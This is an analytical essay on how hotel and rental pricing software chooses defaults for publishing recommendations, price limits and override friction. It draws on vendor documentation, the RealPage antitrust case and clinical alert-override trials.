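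The timing of price changes within the week supports the same conclusion. One manager made 47% of all price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. Most of the other hotels also had a day with very few updates, even though the recommendations kept changing through the week. An earlier paper on the same hotels, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022), found that managers changed many more prices on days when they copied recommendations than on other days, which suggests that copying took much less time per price.

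Garcia and colleagues built a model from their explanation that attention takes effort. In the model, keeping the current price takes the manager no effort, copying the recommendation takes some, and working out a different price takes more. The software's designer makes none of this effort and would like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile.

In the model, the designer has a reason to exaggerate because the manager is more likely to respond to a larger gap. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the software's information justified. If the information justified a $10 increase, the software would recommend about $12, and a manager who copied it would raise the price $2 too much.

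The researchers had no access to the algorithm and inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour. When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, as they might if they expected the software to exaggerate. The researchers tested several other explanations, which fitted the data less well, but they couldn't confirm that the vendor had built in any exaggeration.

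If the estimate is correct, the default affects the recommendations themselves as well as whether they take effect. A vendor has to compete for the manager's attention if its prices lapse when ignored, but not if they publish automatically. Removing the exaggeration accounts for only an estimated 10% or so of the gain from full automation, compared with 80% for more frequent price changes.

The gain also differed widely between hotels using the same software. It was smallest where almost all the variation in the ideal price came from things only the manager could find out. A vendor that gives every hotel the same default will probably set the wrong one for some of them.

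These figures come from a model, since no hotel in the study switched. Garcia and colleagues compared the existing arrangement with handing every price to the software. They didn't estimate what would happen if the software published prices by default and the manager could still override them. That arrangement could do better than either if the manager used the time saved to look into unusual dates, but it could do little better than full automation if the manager stopped looking.

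The nine hotels are mostly small family businesses whose managers have other work to do. Inaction seems to be less of a problem at larger companies. McGoldrick, summarising Noone and Kimes's research across the industry, describes manual overrides as "still rampant". But more attention doesn't guarantee better prices. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management System Override Decision-Making*, point to anchoring and overconfidence in overrides, as HSMAI did.

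Other industries use the opposite default. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites research on a large e-commerce company where algorithms set prices unless a person intervenes. Its own experiment compared people who could hand pricing over to an algorithm, people who received recommendations they could override, and people with no algorithm. Prices were highest in the group without an algorithm, so access to one didn't raise prices in this experiment. However, participants could choose whether to use the algorithm, and a real employee may not have that choice.

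### How hotel systems publish prices automatically

Hotel vendors usually offer both defaults and let the customer switch between them. They call auto-accept "Autopilot", "Auto-Upload" or something similar. IDeaS, an established vendor of hotel pricing software, has long treated automatic publishing as normal. Its *Decisions vs. Recommendations* calls prices "decisions" if the software sends them out automatically and "recommendations" if someone must approve them. The company wants users to "manage by exception", leaving routine changes to the software and looking only at those that may need action. It supports this with a client's account of one New Year's Eve, when a hotel let the software set the prices and gained market share.

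Large hotel groups have moved in the same direction. In its *Q4 2016 Revenue Management Update* (2016), Marriott told franchisees that it was extending automatic publishing of retail rates to all Marriott-branded hotels. In its *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018), the company acknowledged that users had struggled with the more automated version of its system. It advised them to avoid "excessive overrides" and to override only when they had specific information, such as news of an event.

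Smaller hotels generally have to turn on automatic publishing themselves. RoomPriceGenie's *Upload prices* describes a choice between uploading prices by hand and turning on Auto-Upload for a chosen period. According to Rateboard's *Autopilot*, saving the settings doesn't start the feature. The user must also switch it on for each room category and configure any category added later. Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* recommends a "Shadow Phase" of 7 to 14 days, in which the hotel leaves Autopilot off and reviews the recommendations by hand. Mews describes an on/off switch in its Atomize system but doesn't specify whether it starts on or off for a new hotel.

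ZUZU applies its software's prices automatically. A hotel that wants to set its own price must use a "Price Lock", which ZUZU expects to happen "in rare instances". The company gives the example of a hotel that wants to cut its rates after 4 p.m. to fill rooms that night.

Once a customer turns on automatic publishing, the software's prices take effect every day unless someone intervenes. A RoomPriceGenie customer who selects twelve months lets the software update prices for the next year of dates up to 12 times a day without further approval. So it matters who turns the setting on and whether they understood it. A hotelier who turns it on after watching the software for two weeks has made a choice, but a landlord whose vendor confirmed auto-accept during setup, as RealPage's guidance instructed its staff to do, may not have.

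Several vendors let customers have people review prices for nearby dates and automate the rest. Duetto suggests automatically publishing rates for dates more than 30, 60 or 90 days ahead. McCay Tams's *Duetto Launches New Tools To Optimize Hotel Revenue Opportunities* describes a schedule that selects which customer segments are on Autopilot. If a hotel's 1,500 daily prices were spread evenly over a year, a person reviewing only the next 30 days would have about 120 to check, which a manager might actually do. Mistakes on distant dates are also easier to correct, since fewer guests have booked. But people book early for dates like New Year's Eve, so a hotel should also be able to exclude individual dates from automation.

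An override also has a default duration. In RoomPriceGenie's *Fix Prices*, the software suggests $409 and the user fixes the price at $499. The software then stops recalculating that date's price until someone removes the fix. If the hotel chose $499 because of a concert and the organiser cancels it, the price stays at $499 if nobody acts, even though the reason for it is gone. The fixed price also takes precedence over the hotel's own maximum. Mews offers a less drastic alternative in its other system, Mews RMS, where a user can temporarily change the upper and lower limits for a date and let the software keep adjusting the price between them.

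The table sets out the arrangements in four of these systems.

| System | To start automatic publishing | To keep a date or room manual | A manual price lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mews (Atomize) | Turn Autopilot on | Exclude the next few days, a fixed period or everything after an end date | Until the user accepts a recommendation |
| RoomPriceGenie | Turn on Auto-Upload and choose a period | Fix the price for that date or room type | Until the user removes it |
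| Rateboard | Save the settings, then switch on each room category | Fix the rates, separately for each category | While the rates stay fixed |
| Cloudbeds | Turn Autopilot on, ideally after the Shadow Phase | Exclude nearby dates, or lock a date or room type | Until the user unlocks it |

Accepting a recommendation can have opposite effects in Atomize and Cloudbeds. In Atomize, it ends an override and lets the price move again. In Cloudbeds, clicking "Accept" locks that room type, so Autopilot can no longer change it. A manager who moved from Atomize to Cloudbeds and kept accepting recommendations would gradually take room types out of automation, possibly without noticing.

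When a user uploads prices for a date in RoomPriceGenie, the system sends the new prices for every room type on that date, except those with fixed prices. A manager who uploads a corrected price for a suite may therefore also publish the recommended prices for standard rooms, even if they meant to change only the suite.

Users can avoid some of this if the screen shows which default applies. Rateboard displays a blue or red robot on each date, and Mews RMS has a badge under the price. In Hotelitix, a green check mark means that the software is optimising the rate and the user needn't do anything. The check mark helps users see whether a price will change by itself, but it also discourages them from checking whether the price is right.

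### Approve first, delay or publish with undo

Requiring approval before a price changes makes the most sense when there are few prices and each one commits somebody for a long time. A rent that is $50 a month too high costs the tenant $600 over a twelve-month lease, and correcting the listing the next day doesn't change a signed lease. An apartment building may have only a handful of floor plans to price, so a manager can review all of them. At a hotel with 1,500 daily prices, the same default will mostly leave old prices in place.

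A designer can also have the system publish each recommendation after a delay unless someone rejects it. This gives the manager a chance to intervene, and prices can still change if the manager is away for a month. But the manager can only intervene if they hear about the change and are at work before the deadline. At the hotel where the manager made nearly half of the changes on Tuesdays, a 24-hour delay would publish most recommendations before the manager saw them. A week's delay would suit that manager but would be too slow when demand jumps overnight. Rateboard's schedule is close to a short delay because it normally sends prices between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. But any manual rate change also makes it resend all the rates, so a manager can't count on having until the evening to review them.

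Publishing immediately suits prices that change often and do little harm if they are briefly wrong. Prostay's *Automated pricing* applies some pricing strategies automatically and requires approval for others, and users can see and undo the changes on the rate calendar. Undoing a change restores the price but doesn't reverse bookings already made. If the software mistakenly cuts a room from $200 to $120 at midnight and eight guests book before the manager undoes it in the morning, the hotel has lost up to $640 for each night they stay. A mistaken increase is cheaper for the hotel to undo because it may have attracted no bookings. In rental housing, however, a mistaken increase harms tenants who sign before the landlord notices.

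A designer can handle some prices differently from others. A hotel could require approval for prices in the next two weeks and on major holidays, and publish the rest immediately. Atomize's Autopilot offers another useful compromise, an end date after which the user has to accept price changes manually again unless someone decides to renew the automation. Few systems require such a renewal, so a setting that someone turned on three years ago may still be active after everyone who understood it has left.

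### Signs of a badly chosen default

Where recommendations lapse if nobody acts, the clearest warning sign is live prices that are much older than the recommendations, as they were at Garcia and colleagues' hotels. Other signs are price updates that cluster on one day of the week and large gaps between live and recommended prices that managers close by copying the recommendation exactly. In the last case, waiting for the manager's approval delays the change without adding much judgment.

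Where recommendations publish automatically, a designer should look at the locks and fixed prices. A few are normal. If staff have locked whole months, they are using locks as a manual approval step because they don't trust automatic publishing, and the locked prices will go out of date. Overrides that mostly follow a burst of bookings suggest that staff notice bad prices only after guests have booked at them.

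Under either default, the log should record which recommendations someone opened. If a manager opens only 5% of them, changing the default would affect the other 95%, and no change to the review screen would have a comparable effect.

A hotel can use a trial like Cloudbeds' Shadow Phase to estimate how many bad prices automatic publishing would let through, but only if someone reviews every recommendation and records which ones they would reject. If the manager rejects one in five, the hotel should probably correct the settings before turning Autopilot on. A trial during two quiet weeks in November provides little evidence of how the software prices a holiday weekend, so a seasonal hotel should repeat the trial before its busy period or keep pricing manual for those dates in the first year.

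## Approving each price or setting limits in advance

A hotel that sells six room types up to a year ahead has 2,190 prices to set (6 × 365). At ten seconds each, a manager would take about six hours to review them all, and the software may change many of them before the manager finishes. Cloudbeds updates prices as often as hourly. Hotelitix recalculates rates every 15 to 20 minutes, so a hotel with one base rate per date would get 26,000 to 35,000 calculations a day over the same year of dates.

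Alternatively, a manager can set a minimum and a maximum price for each room type in advance. For six room types, that is 12 numbers, few enough to consider carefully. The software then sets prices within those limits.

Apartment landlords have fewer recommendations to review. At the same pace, reviewing prices for a building with five floor plans takes less than a minute a day. But if 20 apartments are available, each with 30 possible move-in dates and 12 lease lengths, the building has 7,200 rents. Software like RealPage's calculates these by rule from the five approved prices.

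### What a person can judge at each level

A manager who reviews each price can use what she knows about that date. If a band has just announced a concert nearby, she can see that a recommended price of $180 is too low. A preset range of $120 to $400, wide enough to cover the whole year, would allow it.

Gradual changes are harder to catch when someone approves each price. A 2% increase may look reasonable on each of ten days, but together the ten increases raise the price by 22%. People who approve prices daily tend to compare each one with the last, whereas setting a maximum requires them to decide the most the hotel or landlord should charge. A maximum is also the simplest way to keep a commitment that isn't built into the model, such as the rent caps that many Houston landlords chose after Hurricane Harvey.

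People can also set a limit before they are under pressure. A minimum rent, or a cap on how much a manager can cut rents in a week, would stop a nervous manager from cutting too far, and a superior would not have to settle each disagreement.

People seem more willing to use the software when they control each price. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants chose the algorithm in 82% of games when they could override each recommendation, but in only 53% when they had to hand over pricing for the whole game. The algorithm had learned to collude, and participants who could override it often undercut it. Market prices averaged about 2.2 when participants could override the algorithm and nearly 3 under full delegation, compared with a monopoly price of 4. Participants couldn't set limits in advance, such as a maximum price of 3, so the experiment doesn't compare that approach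 with approving each price.

A person can review a pricing rule itself if it is simple enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues at China Lodging Group, a budget chain with about 2,000 hotels. The experiment was based on the view that managers won't act on a plan they can't explain. The researchers kept a conventional optimizer for allocating rooms and had the algorithm choose only the average discount, a figure managers already worked with. The discount could be 10%, 20% or 30%, and the whole policy fitted into a table. A manager could check a table like this for odd entries, such as a deep discount for a hotel that is already earning well, before they affected any price.

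The pilot ran from March to June 2015 at five Shanghai hotels, which the researchers drew at random from ten. This design is a reasonable way to test the system's effect on revenue, but it can't show whether managers used the table to catch mistakes.

### Kinds of limit

The table gives an example of each main kind of limit and the mistakes it doesn't prevent.

| Limit | Example | What it doesn't prevent |
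|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum price | $120 to $400 for a standard room | A wrong price inside the range |
| Daily or weekly change | 3% a day and 8% a week | A long run of small changes |
| Partial application | A 5% increase becomes 4% | The rest of the change on later days |
| Time limit | Automation ends on 30 June | Any mistake before that date |
| Stop that calls a person | Changes above 10% wait for approval | Mistakes smaller than 10% |

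A single range for the whole year has to be wide, so hotel software lets users divide it up. Pricepoint has a range for each room type and month, and users can separate weekdays from weekends, so a hotel with six room types could have 288 minimum and maximum prices. Mews' *How to set up or change the minimum and maximum price boundaries* describes up to ten seasons in addition to the default limits, with different limits for each day of the week. With all of these options, the same hotel would have 924 limits to maintain. Narrower ranges catch more bad prices, but maintaining them brings back some of the work the hotel wanted to avoid by not approving each price.

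Some limits are set relative to another number and move with it. The pricing model in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* keeps prices within 15% of a base price, so a room with a $200 base can cost between $170 and $230. The software can change the price any number of times, but only within that range unless the base changes.

A limit can also depend on what competitors charge. In Cloudbeds' Revenue Intelligence, which includes Autopilot, users can set limits relative to the median price of competing hotels, according to Signals Revenue Marketing. If a hotel sets its minimum 20% below the median, a median of $200 gives a minimum of $160. If the median rises to $250, the minimum rises to $200, and Autopilot would no longer accept a price of $180 that was fine the day before, even though nobody at the hotel has decided that $180 is too low.

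A limit on small price changes can conflict with a minimum price. Cloudbeds lets users block changes below a chosen amount, which prevents pointless updates of a dollar or two. Suppose a hotel has set that amount to $5 and then raises its minimum price from $100 to $104. A room priced at $100 is now below the minimum, but the software won't raise the price because the increase would be only $4.

Applying part of a recommended change, as RealPage's partial auto-accept does, mostly delays a large mistake. If faulty data led the software to keep recommending $2,400 for a $2,000 apartment, a 4% daily limit without a weekly one would let the rent reach that amount on the fifth day. Blocking the change entirely would keep the rent at $2,000 until someone reviewed the recommendation.

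A limit that blocks price changes works only if someone is told when it blocks one. Otherwise, the hotel could easily assume the price didn't need to change. According to Prostay's *Automated pricing with Autopilot*, the software makes no change if the price has reached its maximum or the change would exceed the daily limit. The guide includes an answer for users who wonder why nothing is happening.

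### How small changes add up

RealPage's default auto-accept limits are 3% a day and 8% a week. Under these limits, a $2,000 rent could rise 8% a week for four weeks, reaching $2,721, with no human action.

With only the daily limit, the rent could reach $4,576 after the same 28 days, instead of $2,721. The two limits also allow larger dollar increases than decreases, even though the percentages are equal. Four weeks of the largest permitted cuts would lower the rent by $567, to $1,433, while four weeks of the largest permitted increases would raise it by $721.

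The effect of an 8% weekly limit also depends on how the software measures a week. If it compares each price with the price seven days earlier, the rent can't rise by more than 8% in any seven days. If it resets the limit every Monday, the rent could rise by 8% from Friday to Sunday and by another 8% from Monday to Wednesday. That would raise the rent on a $2,000 apartment to $2,333 in six days without any single change breaking a limit.

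A maximum price is the simplest remedy. With a maximum of $2,300, the rent in the four-week example would stop rising on the third day of the second week. A landlord who doesn't want to fix a maximum could limit the total change over a longer period, such as 10% in 90 days, and require a person to approve any change beyond that. That person would see the whole increase from $2,000 to $2,200, which someone approving 2% or 3% at a time would not have had to consider.

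Several reasons for raising a price can also apply on the same night. By default, Prostay adds 10% when a hotel is filling up, 15% for a weekend and 25% in peak season. If all three apply, the software multiplies them, and the price of a $200 room rises 58%, to about $316. The default daily limit of 15% would spread the increase over four days, but only the maximum price would prevent it, as Prostay warns.

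### Limits that favour one direction

Suppose a landlord allows the software to raise a rent by up to 3% a day but to cut it by only 1%. If the software recommends an increase of at least 3% on a strong day and a cut of at least 3% on a weak day, the rent ends up about 2% higher, because 1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197. After ten strong days and ten weak ones, a $2,000 rent would be $2,431. With limits of 3% in both directions, it would be $1,982.

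The rent wouldn't rise forever if the software's recommendations varied around a stable price. Suppose it recommends $2,100 and $1,900 on alternate days and applies each change as far as the limits allow. Starting from $2,000, the rent reaches $2,100 on the third day. After that it moves between $2,079 and $2,100, even though the recommendations average $2,000. The unequal limits keep the rent near the top of the recommended range, which is higher when the recommendations are noisier.

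Someone approving these prices one at a time might not notice the problem, because each rent change goes in the recommended direction. The problem is visible only in the size of the cuts.

A hotel could reasonably set a tighter limit on price cuts than on increases, since a mistaken cut usually costs it more. For tenants, a mistaken increase is worse. The choice of which direction to restrict is therefore partly a choice about who should bear the cost of mistakes, and it should be made explicitly.

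Prostay lets users set separate percentages for raising and cutting prices in response to occupancy. The defaults are a 10% increase and an 8% cut. Applying one after the other would leave a price 1.2% higher, but this difference wouldn't accumulate if the software calculated each change from the hotel's base rate.

### RealPage's floor, lease target, sold-out rule and governor

The Department of Justice alleges that several guardrails in RealPage's AIRM and YieldStar products worked as "one-way ratchets", raising recommended rents or limiting cuts. Its Competitive Impact Statement, which explains the settlement with RealPage, describes them as rules that override how the model normally works. Unlike auto-accept limits, they changed the recommendation before the property manager saw it.

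The software first used competitors' leases to work out a minimum and a maximum rent for similar apartments nearby. It wouldn't recommend a rent below the minimum, called a "hard floor", but it could go above the maximum, called a "soft ceiling". If the range were $1,800 to $2,300, the software would recommend at least $1,800 for a building next to a noisy construction site, even if that building might do best at $1,700. It might recommend $2,400 for a newly renovated building that could get that much.

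A floor is a plausible safety device because it would catch a data error that made the software propose $800 for a $2,000 apartment. But a safeguard against errors should also catch a proposal of $3,200, and a soft ceiling doesn't necessarily do so.

If many landlords in an area use the software, the lowest rent in the group can fall when demand falls only if one of them goes below the recommended minimum or a landlord outside the system cuts its rents. If everyone followed the recommendations, the floor would tend not to fall.

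Managers had some chance of noticing the floor, because a chart on the screen showed the building's position within the market range. They could also override the recommendation and charge less. The other rules would have been harder to notice because they changed the model's objective.

One of these was "revenue protection". Landlords set a target for how many apartments to lease, and the model normally looked for a price that would meet it. If the model predicted too little demand, revenue protection reduced the target instead of lowering the rent enough to meet it. Suppose a landlord wants to fill ten apartments, and the model predicts eight leases at $1,800 or seven at $2,100. Seven leases would bring in $14,700 a month and eight would bring in $14,400, so the software lowers the target to seven and recommends $2,100.

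Leaving an apartment empty can be the right decision, but the landlord in this example had asked for ten leases, perhaps because a half-empty building is harder to sell or refinance. Landlords couldn't turn revenue protection off. One complained to RealPage in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken" because rents weren't falling much in the busy summer season despite many vacancies. A RealPage data scientist explained that revenue protection prevented rent cuts the model would otherwise have recommended.

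The price floor was meant to keep rents from going too low, but it could trigger revenue protection and contribute to an increase. In May 2022, AIRM recommended increases to a landlord that already expected too few leases. No price above the floor would have met the leasing target, so the software lowered the target and looked for the best price for fewer leases. When the landlord complained about revenue protection, the pricing advisor suggested that the landlord lower its own occupancy target, which would have had much the same effect.

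The sold-out rule applied once a floor plan reached its occupancy target, even if some apartments were still empty. The software then recommended the highest rent that competitors charged. Before 2022, it had recommended 95% of the highest rent the floor plan itself had recently achieved. For a $2,000 apartment whose floor plan recently reached $2,100, the old rule recommends $1,995. If the most expensive competitor charges $2,400, the new rule recommends $2,400. A high price for the last few apartments can make sense because the landlord doesn't urgently need to fill them, but that was equally true under the old rule, which didn't copy the most expensive competitor. A landlord that lowered its occupancy target, as the advisor suggested in 2022, would probably also trigger the sold-out rule sooner.

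The last rule was the "governor". If the model calculated that the day's best price would bring in more revenue than the previous day's, the software recommended it. If the best price would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average price instead. With a recent average of $2,000, the software might recommend $2,060 on a strong day. On a weak day with a best price of $1,940, it would recommend $2,000. The two recommendations average $2,030, while the model's best prices average $2,000. If the recent average then includes the $2,060, the recommended price on the next weak day will be a little higher too.

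A rule like this could filter out brief dips in demand. But a strong day can be just as misleading as a weak one, so a rule meant only to smooth out noise would treat both the same way. AIRM did cap recommended increases at 5% in some circumstances, but that cap is much looser than a rule that can cancel a cut entirely, since it still allows a $100 increase on a $2,000 rent.

The complaint gives examples of the guardrails' effects but does not report how often each one changed a recommendation or by how much. If its description is accurate, it supports the conclusion that the guardrails favoured higher rents, but it does not provide enough information to estimate how much more tenants paid because of them.

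### Who should set the limits

The business that owns the hotel or apartments is usually best placed to set the price range and permitted changes, because those choices depend on its strategy. The person on site can propose exceptions for particular dates or apartments. The vendor is better placed to write technical checks, such as one that stops the software if yesterday's bookings are missing, as long as customers can see when a check has changed a price.

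A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement requires symmetrical limits that the user sets. The law firm Reed Smith advises other vendors to "eliminate one-way pricing guardrails."

Requiring the customer to enter a number is a simple way to get a decision. Right Revenue makes hotels responsible for their minimum and maximum rates and won't move a hotel to its newer algorithm until they are set. A default limit such as 3% a day works immediately, but a company can use it without anyone considering whether 3% is appropriate.

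A limit offers little protection if the vendor can easily persuade the customer to loosen it. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept turn it on with limits of 0%. At that setting, it would never accept a change. The landlord would then have agreed to auto-accept in principle, and the advisor would only have to argue for wider limits. RealPage's internal training described the eventual goal as "very wide parameters", which would in effect accept every recommendation. A landlord could protect itself by writing down why it chose a limit and what evidence would justify a wider one.

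Even limits that a landlord sets itself may be influenced by its competitors. According to the complaint, the revenue management director at Camden, one of the landlords in the case, asked a LivCor executive in September 2020 how LivCor was doing with renewal increases, and Camden's team then raised its cap on renewals to get the same gains. People made this decision, and because they changed a rule rather than a single rent, one conversation could affect many rents at once.

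### When to reconsider them

A change to a limit needs more care than a change to a price. When a Cloudbeds user saves a new minimum or maximum, the software checks for rates outside the limit and usually produces new recommendations within five minutes. If Autopilot is on, the software applies them at the next update. If a manager types $150 instead of $1,500 as the maximum for a suite, the software could cut the price on every unlocked date priced above $150. Cloudbeds displays a general warning to check the limits. It would help more if the screen also showed how many prices the new limit would change, and by how much, before the user saved it.

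Hotels should review their limits before each season and after anything that changes what a room is worth, such as a renovation or a new competitor. Seasonal limits in Mews repeat every year, so a Christmas maximum that a manager chose after one weak December will apply again the next year unless someone changes it. Hotelitix recommends entering limits at least 400 days ahead so that they are in place when the software starts pricing new dates. This is sensible, but hotels know very little about demand that far ahead, so they should review those limits once bookings begin.

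A trial period helps hotels choose their first limits. Cloudbeds advises hotels to adjust their minimum and maximum rates during the Shadow Phase, before they turn on Autopilot. After that, Prostay suggests checking the activity log weekly; if one strategy changes prices far more often than the others, its thresholds are probably too tight.

### What badly set limits look like

The most obvious sign that a limit is set wrong is a price that stays at its minimum or maximum for weeks. A few peak nights at the maximum are normal. If every Saturday is at the maximum and the hotel sells out early each time, the maximum is probably too low. Prices that stay at the minimum while rooms are empty are harder to interpret, because the minimum may be too high or there may be no demand. The hotel could lower the minimum for a few dates and see whether bookings follow.

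A hotel can estimate what a limit costs by recording the price the software would have recommended without it. If the maximum is $250 and the software would have recommended $310 for ten rooms on each of 20 Saturdays, the limit cost the hotel up to $12,000, if those rooms would still have sold at that price. The owner may accept that loss to keep regular guests, but should know roughly how large it is. The same record would expose a rule like RealPage's floor, because every change the rule made would be an increase.

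Prostay marks a room type "Out of Bounds" if its current rate is outside its range. This can happen when someone sets a rate by hand or narrows the range after a rate is set. If it happens often, the people who set the prices and the people who set the limits probably disagree about what the hotel should charge.

Limits that nobody has changed since installation are another warning sign. If a hotel's costs rise by 4% a year, a minimum price of $100 that just covered them three years ago would now need to be about $112. An old limit may still be correct, so the software should record when someone last reviewed it as well as when it was last changed. A vendor can also check how many of its customers still have the default limits. If nearly all of them do, most have probably never decided how far the software should move their prices.

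## Designing the way to reject a recommendation

Suppose a property manager opens the pricing software at 9:10 and has until 9:30 to deal with twelve recommendations. She can accept all twelve with one click, but each rejection takes three minutes because she has to write an explanation. She thinks five are wrong. Rejecting all five would take 15 minutes, leaving her 25 seconds to look at each of the twelve prices. If a tenant keeps her on the phone until 9:20, she has time for at most three rejections. Her acceptance rate would then be at least 75% instead of 58%, although her opinion of the prices is the same.

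A property manager may not find it worthwhile to reject a price she thinks is slightly wrong. Suppose she values her time at $30 an hour, so a three-minute rejection costs her $1.50, and her bonus is 1% of the building's income. If a recommended rent is a little too high and will cost the owner a net $100 because the apartment stays empty longer, her share of the loss is $1, so she does better by accepting it.

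In general, she gains from rejecting a price only if *sL* > *c*, where *L* is the loss she expects the owner to avoid, *s* is her share of it and *c* is what the rejection costs her. With these numbers, *L* must be more than $150. The owner, who pays for her three minutes, would want her to reject any price that loses more than about $1.50. If the expected loss is between those two amounts, it makes sense for her to accept a price that the owner would want her to reject.

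Small changes to the design move her threshold a lot. If one rejection in five leads to a ten-minute call with her regional manager, the average cost of a rejection rises by $1 and the threshold rises to $250. If she can pick a reason from a list in 15 seconds, the threshold falls to $12.50. Doubt also reduces what she can expect to gain from a rejection. If she thinks rejecting a price has a 60% chance of saving the owner $100 and a 40% chance of costing the owner $100, the expected saving is only $20 and her share is 20 cents.

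Many managers care about their buildings more than this calculation implies, and some worry more about being blamed for an empty apartment than about losing three minutes. The calculation also leaves out the tenant, who pays the difference if the rent is too high.

### Required reasons for prescribing antibiotics

The evidence on this kind of friction is better in medicine, where hospitals and clinics have tested it in randomised trials. Clinical decision-support software checks a doctor's order against the patient's record and displays a warning, called an alert, if it finds a problem. A doctor who goes ahead anyway overrides the alert, much as a property manager overrides a recommended price.

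The best-known trial of required reasons involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes its three interventions, which were randomly assigned alone or in combination. The first, "accountable justification," prompted clinicians to write a reason when they prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics seldom help, such as flu and acute bronchitis. The second suggested other treatments. The third sent clinicians a monthly email comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescriptions.

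Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits over 18 months in practices with the justification prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the prompt accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Asking clinicians to justify their prescriptions apparently did more than suggesting other treatments, which had no statistically significant effect.

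The effect faded when the prompts stopped. In the follow-up, the estimated rate of inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% within a year, while the control group's rate kept falling, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. Only the clinicians who had received the comparison emails still did significantly better than the control group. The prompt seems to have restrained clinicians while it was on the screen without changing their habits much.

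An earlier pilot of the same interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), found no significant effect. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, which left little room for any one intervention to stand out. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. That interval includes large effects in both directions, so the pilot doesn't contradict the larger trial.

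The trial can't show whether the effect came mainly from the time it takes to write a justification or from the chance that a colleague would read it in the patient's record. A one-click reason will do little if the effort matters most. But if the possible reader matters most, a short reason could work nearly as well as a long one, and the designer should think harder about who receives it.

### A stop that required a phone call

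A designer can go further and block an action until the user contacts someone. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of such a "hard stop" with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin more likely to bleed.

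When a clinician in the test group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order and displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" except in urgent cases. To override the block, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a certain kind of pneumonia. In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk.

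Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the 194 stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 similar orders in the control group. The share who reordered the drug was therefore about half as large in the test group, at 43% compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar write that the test group was 88% less likely to reorder it, a figure that refers to the odds. The trial counted only what happened within ten minutes, so it may have missed control clinicians who changed their minds after a later call from the pharmacist.

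Both arrangements could lead to a conversation between a clinician and a pharmacist, but they differed mainly in who had to call. Similarly, for a disputed price, it matters whether the manager must get permission before the price changes or a supervisor must call afterwards to object.

The researchers had to end the trial early because four patients in the test group didn't get drugs when they needed them. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The ethics board had at first been so sure the stop would work that it questioned whether the control group should go without it. A few months later, it decided the stop was too risky to continue.

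There was no sign in the patients' records that the delays had caused an infection or a clot. Nobody had counted how many bleeds the stop prevented, so Strom and Schinnar couldn't say whether it did more good than harm. The stop's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

Clinicians used the built-in pneumonia exception only seven times, so it did not become a routine way around the hard stop. That is encouraging for designers who worry that managers will abuse any easy exception. But a list of exceptions covers only the cases its designer anticipated, and a hard stop does harm in the cases the list omits. A property manager who has just learned that a building's heating will be off for a week shouldn't have to find a regional manager before she can hold back a rent increase.

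### How often overrides are right

Clinicians override most alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites override rates of 73% in large South Korean hospitals and 62% to 95% in other countries. Many of these overrides are correct, even though rates this high would alarm a pricing vendor.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies, but only 26.4% for suggestions based on the patient's age and 2.2% for those based on kidney function.

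The 60% average is therefore a poor guide to where to add friction. If the hospital required a written reason for every override, staff would have to explain 98 correct decisions and two mistakes for every 100 duplicate-drug alerts they overrode. For every 100 kidney alerts, they would have to explain 98 mistakes and two correct decisions. A hotel may find a similar split if it sorts its rejections by cause. Rejections based on a local event might usually turn out well, while rejections of ordinary weekday price increases might not.

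Users who override often aren't necessarily careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 Boston-area primary care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and found that 68% were appropriate. But the inappropriate overrides included drug combinations that could cause heart problems or a dangerous fall in blood pressure, even though the practices had already removed many unimportant alerts.

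### What people enter when they must give a reason

The clinicians in that study had to choose a coded reason before they could continue. They chose "Will monitor as recommended" most often, for 44% of the overrides. Slight and colleagues checked the records for 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the clinician had done the monitoring in only 43 of them.

Clinicians chose "Other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those cases. The reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80, so most of these clinicians probably had a reason and didn't bother to type it. Whether someone fills in the explanation is weak evidence of whether they thought about the decision.

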